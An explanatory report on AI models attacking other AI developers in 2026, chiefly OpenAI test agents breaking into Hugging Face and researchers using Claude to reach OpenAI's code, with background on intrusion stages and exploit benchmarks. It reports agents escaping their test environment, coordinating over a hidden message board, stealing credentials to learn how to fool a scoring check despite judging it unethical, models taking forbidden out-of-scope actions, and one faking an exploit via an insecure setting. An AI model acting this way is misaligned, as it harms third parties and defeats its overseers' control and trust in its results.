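# Cross-lab cybersecurity risk: attacks on one AI developer's systems by another developer's model

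## What a cross-lab attack is and how an intrusion works

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 25 July, three security researchers used Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to take over OpenAI employees' accounts and reach the company's internal code repository.

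Both were cross-lab attacks, in which one developer's AI model carries out much of an intrusion into another AI developer's systems. Here, an agent is an AI model set to work through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Hugging Face is better known for storing and distributing other people's models, so "cross-lab" covers both events only if "lab" is read slightly loosely.

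### Three forms of attack

Cross-lab attacks differ mainly in who picked the target. In an outsider-directed attack, someone who works for neither lab uses one lab's model to attack the other. In an undirected attack, a lab's own agents get into another company's systems although nobody told them to. In a lab-directed attack, a lab uses its own model to attack a rival.

Outsiders directed the OpenAI intrusion. The researchers worked for Hacktron, which CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes as a small firm in India. They chose OpenAI, guessed at a route in, and reported what they had found. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic's Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* likewise says that a person ran the operation and Claude did parts of it quickly. According to Hacktron (2026), the team's wider campaign also targeted Meta and used OpenAI's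 GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Claude.

Nobody directed the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had given its agents hacking exercises to solve, and agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises. In an outside inquiry, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, attributed the attack to a badly specified goal rather than malice.

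Anthropic's models have also carried out undirected intrusions. On 30 July the company reported that Claude models had reached the open internet and got into real organisations' systems in three of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. According to Financial Express, the models were told in the test instructions that there was no internet connection, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got past controls meant to keep them offline. The three organisations may not have been AI developers, so Anthropic's cases are better evidence of how an undirected intrusion can begin than of one lab's exposure to another. The tendency to overstep limits is not confined to one company's models, though. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tried on its cybersecurity tests sometimes took an action that was out of scope or expressly forbidden.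 Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

No lab-directed attack seems to have become public, but that may not mean none has happened, because such intrusions can be hard to notice and harder to trace. Hacktron's researchers repeatedly crashed various companies' image-processing software by sending thousands of malformed images, and they know of only one company, Shopify, that detected the activity. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could not tell which model was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later, partly because stolen Hugging Face credentials turned up in files those agents had left behind. If OpenAI had been less forthcoming, Hugging Face might never have learned whose model it was. It is also possible that no lab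 has tried, since a lab that wants to learn from a rival's model has an easier method that does not require breaking in.

### Copying a model without breaking in

That method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the "student") on the outputs of a stronger one (the "teacher"). Most distillation is routine, such as when a company makes smaller and cheaper versions of its own models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, which often relies on covert or indirect access to someone else's model.

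In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a figure that eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* repeats. MiniMax generated over 13 million of them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Even when the accounts are fake, each exchange is still a question sent to a service built to answer questions. The student's developer collects a large number of answers, but it does not get the teacher's files or access to the company's machines.

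Distillation is harder to distinguish from intrusion when the copier seeks something the provider meant to hide. On 30 September OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working that a model produces before its visible answer. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*, the operators manipulated conversations until the reasoning became visible, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers a later round of allegations, which it treats mainly as a possible breach of service terms, and notes that nobody has published logs or training data to settle them. None of this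 is a lab-directed attack in the sense used here, although the companies often call distillation an "attack".

### What an AI developer has to lose

An intruder can take things that cannot be obtained by questioning a model, most obviously its weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that hold its abilities. Someone who copies the weights can run the model beyond the developer's control. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, is the standard treatment of the problem. It defines five security levels, matched to attackers that range from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which notes that Reuters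 could not verify the report. If the report is right, the two companies can probably keep out ordinary criminals but cannot count on keeping out a state.

Research know-how is also worth stealing, including which training methods work, which experiments failed and what the lab plans to try next. In a later report, RAND calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights" and judges it harder to protect than weights because it is spread across a lab. Weights are a set of files, while know-how is in documents, chat messages and source code that much of the staff needs to read every day.

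A second danger is that an intruder could change the source code. In 2026 many companies use AI labs' tools in their own software development, so a malicious change to such a tool can spread to everyone who uses it. GMO Flatt Security found a flaw that made this possible in a tool Anthropic publishes for running its coding agent automatically on projects stored at GitHub, the code-hosting service. Anthropic's repository for the tool also ran the tool, so an attacker could have altered its code and spread the change to downstream projects. The flaw has been mitigated, but attackers were already exploiting variants of the same misconfiguration before the researcher published the finding.

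Intruders can also steal accounts and stored credentials, and have already done so. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. These were criminal break-ins with no known link to a rival lab. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports the theft of account and billing records, datasets, and "secrets", the keys that let people and programs log in to other systems. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that partially built AI models were also taken. Customers of Notion, which used Fireworks as a supplier, were among those affected. An AI developer holds other companies' data as well as its own, and a thief who gets its stored keys may be able to break into those companies too.

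### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers rarely land directly on the thing they want. A typical intrusion starts on some exposed and not very important machine and works inward.

Every company runs machines that outsiders can connect to, such as a website, a help forum, or a service that processes customers' files. The intruder searches these machines for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw. The intruder hopes it will give them remote code execution, the ability to run their own commands on someone else's computer over a network. Both July intrusions achieved this with a type of file the service was meant to accept: a dataset uploaded to Hugging Face and an image uploaded to OpenAI's help forum.

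The flaw can be in software the company didn't write. Nearly all software relies on dependencies, which are pieces of software usually written by others. For example, a forum that accepts pictures depends on a code library to read them. Hacktron's researchers had looked at the forum software before and thought it would be hard to attack, so they targeted the image library instead.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so the defender has no update to install and has to rely on other barriers. An n-day is a vulnerability that the maker has already fixed but that remains wherever nobody has installed the fix. N-days can persist even on regularly updated servers, because many servers run an older version of a program for stability and depend on backports, which are fixes from the newer version applied to the older one. If a backport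 never arrives, a machine can look fully up to date and still have a flaw that the maker fixed long ago. The line between zero-days and n-days also blurs when a maker fixes a flaw without announcing it as a security issue, as happened with the image library in the OpenAI intrusion.

An intruder with a foothold controls one machine, which may be unimportant in itself but may store passwords or keys, or handle tokens. A token is a piece of data that proves to a service that its holder has logged in and specifies what the holder may do. To the service, someone who presents a stolen token looks much like the rightful owner. Intruders can sometimes get credentials without exploiting anything, because people leave them exposed. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset.

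Single sign-on (SSO) lets a person use one login for several services. It is convenient and in many ways safer than a dozen separate passwords, but it can make a stolen credential much more useful to an attacker. If a weakly protected service can obtain tokens that a well-protected one accepts, an attacker who breaks into the first can also get into the second. According to Hacktron's account of OpenAI's login system, the forum was only one way in, and any other service using the same login would have worked as well.

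From there the intruder moves toward more valuable systems (lateral movement) and tries to gain higher rights on each (privilege escalation). A sandbox is meant to block this movement by keeping a program from affecting anything outside an isolated environment, and escaping one usually takes another vulnerability. An exploit chain uses several vulnerabilities in sequence, each giving the access needed for the next. According to OpenAI, the intruder at Hugging Face went from running its first commands on a single worker machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

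AI products give intruders a way to move between systems without exploiting another flaw. A connector is a standing link that lets an AI product act in a user's other accounts, such as GitHub or Slack. An intruder who takes over the user's AI account can use every connector attached to it. The Hacktron researchers, who had begun their intrusion with Anthropic's model, used a connector for the final step. They asked an employee's Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to propose a change to OpenAI's code repository, and it did, so they reached the code without having to attack GitHub.

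What an intruder does after reaching its target depends on its purpose. Hacktron only made a harmless proposal, to prove that it had access without reading the code. OpenAI's agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The same access would have let someone steal code, or plant a change and leave.

### Where a model can help

A model can help at each of these points, though not equally well. Finding a flaw partly takes patient reading, which models are good at. Hacktron's researchers chose to examine the forum's image library and pointed Claude Opus 4.8 at it, and the model found that certain security fixes were missing.

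Writing a working exploit is harder, but models improved quickly at it during 2026. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn each of 898 real vulnerabilities into a working exploit. In the first published results, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the best model solved 157 of them, about 17%, and most of the models tested solved fewer than 15. Those results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch's index of exploit-writing skill. Hacktron saw Opus 4.8 fail over several sessions to get past a standard memory protection, and Opus 5 succeed within hours of its release.

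An exploit that works on the attacker's own computer often fails on the target, which may run a different version of the software on a different processor. Adapting it used to take up much of an expert's time. Hacktron says its team adapted its exploit to each new company in one or two days, usually without knowing which version of the library the company was running. OpenAI's agents did something similar inside their own test environment, modifying a published exploit for a recent flaw in the Linux operating system until it worked on the machine they were running on.

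The two July cases differ somewhat on how much human help models need with the later steps (privilege escalation, lateral movement and the search for credentials). Hacktron says that models also helped with these steps but that skilled human guidance remained important. At Hugging Face, the agents carried out the whole sequence without human direction. They were running with reduced safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse, or a provider block, harmful requests), and there were hundreds of them, sharing credentials and techniques. The Hugging Face case is therefore evidence of what such models can do with reduced safeguards, but poor evidence of what a customer could get from the version on sale.

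Hacktron says it spent less than $3,000 on model usage for its entire campaign, which took three people two months and covered several large companies. That figure leaves out the researchers' time, and it comes from a firm in the security business. Even if the true cost were several times higher, many people could afford it.

For now, access to the models limits them. Labs offer their strongest hacking abilities mainly through vetted access, which loosens cyber restrictions for users whose identity or work the provider has checked. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the maker's control, had not caught up when Epoch AI examined them after the Hugging Face incident. Epoch cited estimates that put GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, level with Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI predicts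 that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as its own.

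## Before July 2026: how labs guarded themselves and what models could exploit

Before the summer of 2026, people who worried about security at AI labs mostly thought of human thieves, such as foreign spies, criminals, and employees who might leave with the company's secrets. RAND built its 2024 security levels around such people. A lab at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and at level 2 it can also keep out professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds organised criminal groups and insiders. A lab at level 4 can withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and at level 5 it can withstand their highest-priority operations.

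RAND distinguished these attackers largely by how many skilled people, how much time and how much money they had. That made sense in 2024, when hacking skill was scarce and expensive, but it becomes less reliable if a small team can get some of that skill from a model for a few thousand dollars. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had got no further than level 3 by December 2026. If that is right, the labs had not finished preparing even for human attackers.

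### Breaches and warnings inside the labs

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI's internal staff forum and took details about GPT-4, the company's main model at the time. According to a Reuters story that The Indian Express carried in November 2026, OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. If that's right, any employee's account would have been enough to read the details about GPT-4.

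Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo that year called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. Insiders were also a danger. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

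Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some had concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Staff complained that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could also see details of projects unrelated to their own work, and that much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. Three of the five also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models, and that employees often modified these tools without anyone checking the changes for security problems.

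OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The critics are unnamed, and they spoke after the summer's events had made their warnings look right. Still, two of their complaints have outside support. Hacktron's researchers reached the shared repository in July, and that month OpenAI's own agents got past the controls on their test environment.

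Anthropic seems to have had a similar weakness. In late October 2026, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into the company and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic user account records.

Labs had these habits because AI research grew out of universities, and because sharing work freely makes it easier to hire researchers and may speed up discoveries. The size of OpenAI's repository may also have protected it a little, because an outsider would have struggled to find anything useful in it. Size protects a repository much less when an intruder can use an AI agent to read it.

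### From finding flaws to exploiting them

In early 2026, models were already good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025. But when Anthropic asked the same model to write exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, even with the browser's sandbox removed.

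The gap exists because a flaw usually gives an attacker very little at first. A typical flaw lets a program read or write a few bytes of memory that it shouldn't touch, which by itself tends to crash the program. To get further, the attacker has to work out what is stored near those bytes and change it so that, often after several more steps, they can run their own commands. Modern software also shuffles its memory layout and isolates its riskier parts to make this harder.

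Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected partners, narrowed the gap considerably. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (2026) reports that the model produced 181 working exploits from the same set of Firefox flaws, compared with two for Opus 4.6. It also wrote a complete exploit for a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, with no human help after the first instruction. Anthropic's researchers said they hadn't trained it to do this, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic also reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked the model in the evening to look for a way to run commands remotely, and found a finished exploit the next morning.

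All of that came from the model's developer, and some people suspected it was marketing. Epoch AI investigated and concluded that the jump was real. Some of the doubters had been discussing an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Models also already scored so close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used for comparison that a large difference between them would hardly have shown up.

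### A Chrome exploit for $2,283

Few people could use Mythos Preview, so it was at least as important to know what someone could do with a model already on sale. Three months before Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI, the company's chief technology officer, Mohan Pedhapati, tried to find out using Opus 4.6. He describes the attempt in Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026).

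Pedhapati's target was Discord, a chat program. Like many desktop programs, it contains its own copy of the Chrome browser, and that copy was nine major versions out of date. Pedhapati asked Claude to read through the fixes Google had made since then and pick a flaw it could exploit. Over 22 sessions, Claude tried 27 approaches that failed, and Pedhapati eventually chose a flaw for it in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs embedded in web pages. No public exploit existed for this flaw, but Claude used the record of Google's fix to get control of some of the browser's memory in about a day. Pedhapati then gave it a second, already disclosed flaw, which let it get past another of V8's protections. The finished exploit chain opened the computer's calculator, a traditional and harmless way to show that an attacker can run any program they choose.

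The work took about a week and cost $2,283. Claude processed 2.3 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Pedhapati spent about 20 hours getting it unstuck. He says he never touched the debugging software and taught Claude nothing about exploitation. He watched for when it was repeating itself, closed hopeless sessions and suggested better targets. Claude forgot what it had tried and guessed at memory layouts it could have checked. At one point it switched on an insecure setting that let it open the calculator without exploiting anything.

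It's hard to know how much this depended on Pedhapati's expertise. He already knew how to exploit one of the flaws Claude failed to exploit, and his sense of which leads were promising probably helped a lot. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* presents the episode as AI speeding up exploit development rather than doing it autonomously, which seems fair. The target was also relatively easy. Discord's main window ran without a sandbox, so the exploit didn't need a third flaw. A real attacker would still have had to find a weakness in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

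The V8 flaw was still present in the version of Chrome inside Claude Desktop, Anthropic's own program for using Claude on a computer. Claude Desktop had a sandbox, but Pedhapati was about 60% confident that someone with a few thousand dollars and enough patience could still break into the program. He didn't try.

### Old flaws and slow updates

Pedhapati's method works on n-days. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that these are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because an attacker can learn from the fix where the flaw was. An expert used to need a good deal of time to compare the old and new code, which gave everyone else a chance to install the update. If a model can do most of that work in a day or a week, a company that updates once a month is exposed for much of the month.

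The people who write the fixes were also falling behind. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, most of them correct (InfoQ, 2026). Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* covers the first month of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners searched important software for flaws. In a separate scan of open-source projects, Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. This doesn't make using models for defence a mistake, since attackers could have found the same flaws. But finding flaws faster makes software safer only if people can also fix them and install the fixes faster.

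### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the same skill on 898 real vulnerabilities, which provides broader evidence than a single browser exploit. OpenAI's agents were working on this benchmark when they attacked Hugging Face two months later.

Each task gives the model a program with a known flaw, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. The model has two hours to turn the trigger into an exploit that runs unauthorized commands. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret value that only such commands can reach. Another AI model then reads the record of the attempt and checks whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. The researchers ran the models with providers' safeguards switched off to measure ability rather than willingness.

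They also switched off the target software's standard defences, such as the random shuffling of memory. Afterwards they turned these defences back on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. The table shows results for four of the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Ordinary programs (of 520) | Chrome's V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) | Total | Still solved with defences on |
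|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

The last column is the most relevant to an actual attack. Ordinary defences stopped more than two thirds of the best model's exploits and all of Opus 4.6's. In one case, GPT-5.4 had turned a harmless-looking crash report into full control of V8, but could no longer do so once the defences were restored. But an attacker needs only one working exploit, and Mythos Preview still had 45 with the defences on.

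The totals probably understate what the models could do. Each model got a single attempt per flaw, and nobody knows how many of the flaws can be exploited at all. Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks when the researchers gave it six hours instead of two, while Opus 4.6 made little progress after the first 30 minutes. The models also solved different tasks, and together they exploited 239 of the flaws.

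Models often retrieved the secret value by exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of the 226 tasks where it retrieved the value, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of 210. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying, but sometimes it abandoned the assigned flaw as hopeless and searched for another. This habit is valuable in a security researcher with a clear scope, but worrying in an agent that doesn't respect its scope.

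ExploitGym covers only one stage of an intrusion. The model doesn't have to choose a target, find the flaw or move between machines afterwards. ExploitGym also leaves out Windows and phones. A high score therefore shows that one of the hardest steps has become easier, but not that a model can break into a company.

Scores kept rising after May. OpenAI reported 33.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, according to the security company Penligent, which would be about 300 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI allowed longer runs, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. Penligent's comparison also covers ExploitBench, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built around V8. ExploitBench awards partial credit in five stages, up to running any command on the target, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.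 GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale, scored 73.5%, close to the 74.2% scored by Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from the public in April. The newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%.

### Models inside a company's cloud

Many intrusions don't need an exploit of this kind. Companies that rent computers from cloud providers write long, complicated rules about which people and programs may use what, and a mistake in those rules can be as useful to an intruder as a flaw in the software. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models over two weeks on a copy of its own research platform that had no real users or data. This may be the closest public test to what an intruder would face inside an AI lab, since AISI also runs models and must keep each researcher's data separate.

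AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, either as an insider or through a stolen login. The attacker's goal was to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. One model found a five-step attack, with each step depending on the last, that gave access to other people's work without those people having to do anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in model usage.

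The models were less useful when they only read the source code. They reported many problems as "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that a lot of these were minor or impossible to exploit. In some cases AISI had deliberately chosen the design that the model flagged, and in others the model hadn't checked for a protection elsewhere in the code that already dealt with the problem. Sorting through the reports took so much expert time that this method, which looked cheapest, used the most human labour. An attacker with live access has less of this trouble because they can test each idea.

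When an agent tries different approaches, it leaves signs that defenders can detect. AISI's more advanced monitoring detected some of the agent's behaviour, such as its repeated attempts to take on other identities, but a basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing. AISI used the same monitoring on its real platform, so it would have depended on the advanced system to catch a real intruder.

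### Anthropic's October 2026 report

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic published five attacks that an unreleased research model had developed against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes the Chrome attack, which opened the calculator on a Mac after the user loaded a web page, with no further click. After what Anthropic described as some initial guidance, the model had combined four flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox of a standard Chrome installation. Pedhapati's chain in April had used two flaws that others had already reported, in an outdated browser with no sandbox, and had needed 20 hours of his attention.

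The Linux attack is a particular concern for people who run servers because it gave the attacker complete control of any machine that accepted a certain kind of network connection, without a password or any action by a user. IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel* reports that the attack depended on precise timing, but a failed attempt did not crash the machine, so the attacker could keep trying. In the demonstration, it took 48 minutes to find out how the machine's memory was arranged and another five to take control.

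The other three attacks did less. The Safari attack let a malicious website read a visitor's browsing history and act on other sites where the visitor was logged in. The Android attack required a stolen phone and a cable. The Windows attack could crash a server and keep it down, but it couldn't run commands or steal data, as Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) points out.

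Anthropic reported the flaws to the makers before publishing and said the makers had fixed them. Mynavi News notes that another outlet could find no public record of the Android fix, and that only some versions of Linux have received theirs. Root.cz adds that nobody has independently repeated Anthropic's results. The Italian site TuttoTech, in *Anthropic* (2026), points out that the company didn't name the model or fully explain how much of the work people did. That second omission makes it hard to judge how much models had improved since April. The large number of confirmed flaws is stronger evidence. Google assigned official identifiers to 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic had reported, 13 of which were ways out of the sandbox.

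### When an AI account became a way in

While models were getting better at breaking into software, AI companies were giving their products more access to customers' systems. In the early days of ChatGPT, someone who took over an employee's account would mostly have found old conversations. Those could be embarrassing or even valuable, but they didn't let the intruder into other systems. Coding agents changed this because they need access to a company's code to do much useful programming.

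An employee who wants to use Codex on a company project connects it to GitHub, which issues a token that lets Codex read the code and propose changes on the employee's behalf. The employee approves this once, and Codex can then start work whenever the employee asks, without a new login. Connectors are meant to provide this ongoing access, which also makes them attractive to thieves.

BeyondTrust, a security company, found a flaw in Codex that exposed these GitHub tokens. OpenAI fixed it between December 2025 and January 2026. Someone who stole a token through the flaw could have used it directly on GitHub, with whatever permissions the employee had given Codex, without the employee's password or a flaw in GitHub itself. Even a company that guarded its GitHub logins carefully could have had its code stolen this way, because a second company, OpenAI, was also using a token that gave access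 to the code.

Other AI tools had similar flaws. BeyondMachines describes one in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome that could have let attackers obtain access tokens for a user's Gmail and Google Drive. Anthropic fixed it in January 2026. TechRadar's *Security experts flag another worrying issue with Anthropic AI systems* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in a tool that developers use to test connections between AI products and data sources. A malicious website could combine this flaw with an old browser flaw to run commands on the developer's computer.

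Stealing a token requires a flaw like these, but someone who has taken over the employee's AI account may not need one. They can ask the agent to use the connector for them, as Hacktron's researchers later did at OpenAI. Fixing the Codex flaw couldn't prevent that, because the intruder's requests look to GitHub like any others from that employee's agent.

An intruder can also use such an account to find internal documents. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing reported by The Indian Express, he had also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to search for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He had his own access to the tool, but an outsider who took over an employee's account could have asked it the same questions without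 first learning where OpenAI kept its documents.

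## July to September 2026: test agents break into other companies

In early July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its model GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could exploit software. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents, and had never meant to release it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that the research model powered about 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the report of the METR and Redwood inquiry).

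### Exercises with no solution

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. Many were probably assigned flaws that were impossible to exploit, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer an agent ran, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they all downloaded software packages from the same internal store. On 8 July, agents that were stuck found they could leave notes for one another there. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. A few agents became coordinators and handed out work to the others. Agents also escaped the test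 environment through flaws in its supporting software.

### Why they went to Hugging Face

Hugging Face concluded in a technical timeline of 27 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' recorded reasoning and came to a somewhat different conclusion. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates the secret value that proves success, so they already had an answer for every task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, in which another AI model checks how each agent got its answer, and they expected to fail that check. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked and how to fool it.

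The agents attacked a company to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the values they already had.

The badly specified goal that Philip Torr blamed explains only part of the attack. The instructions told each agent to use its assigned flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in, because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help other agents.

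OpenAI thinks its training encouraged the agents to collaborate and to cheat. It had trained its models to collaborate when they had a tool for doing so, and some had learned to collaborate without one. It had also rewarded some agents for cheating. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. The agent found a way to copy the original, and the training system rewarded it.

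The METR and Redwood inquiry is probably the best evidence of motive because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, but it has serious limits. Although the investigators took no payment, they had only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to search it. They found that it made errors and uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about.

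Files that the agents left behind offer a partial check on the inquiry. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes 510 of them, which the security company recovered from two public repositories on Hugging Face. One tool searched Hugging Face's systems for names connected with the test. Others listed everything in Hugging Face's cloud account or looked through stored copies of hard drives, which HiddenLayer considers much more than the test called for. This doesn't refute the inquiry, because an agent that doesn't know where a clue might be could search everywhere. But to Hugging Face, such a search would have looked just like preparation for a much larger theft.

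### What the agents reached

Hugging Face previews datasets for its users, so its servers have to open files that strangers upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of these servers return its internal files, including stored credentials. At about 16:00 UTC, another agent got a server to run commands. Agents eventually ran code on 41 production servers.

Configuration mistakes at Hugging Face then gave the agents much wider access. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, one stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several groups of machines at 22:43 that night. The credential belonged to a shared service that had those rights only because its account was misconfigured. The agents also found a key to the company's private network that let them reach 181 devices, and they collected credentials for the company's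 cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.

Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggest a connection to ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym. Agents also copied four of the company's own private code repositories and gained the ability to change code. OpenAI reports that on 13 July an agent modified a private repository and proposed the change as a draft, which nobody merged. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report unless the review counted only changes that remained. OpenAI and Hugging Face agree that nothing the agents altered reached the software Hugging Face releases. This matters because many other developers download models and code from Hugging Face and run them on their own machines.

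### What Hugging Face's monitoring saw

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits this system with flagging the intrusion by connecting several signals.

The system doesn't seem to have done so quickly. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced alerts during the attack, but nobody rated them serious enough or connected them in time. The security training organisation SANS notes that each of the agents' early probes was too minor to be escalated. Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the agents had probably been inside for most of the weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the timing was part of the problem.

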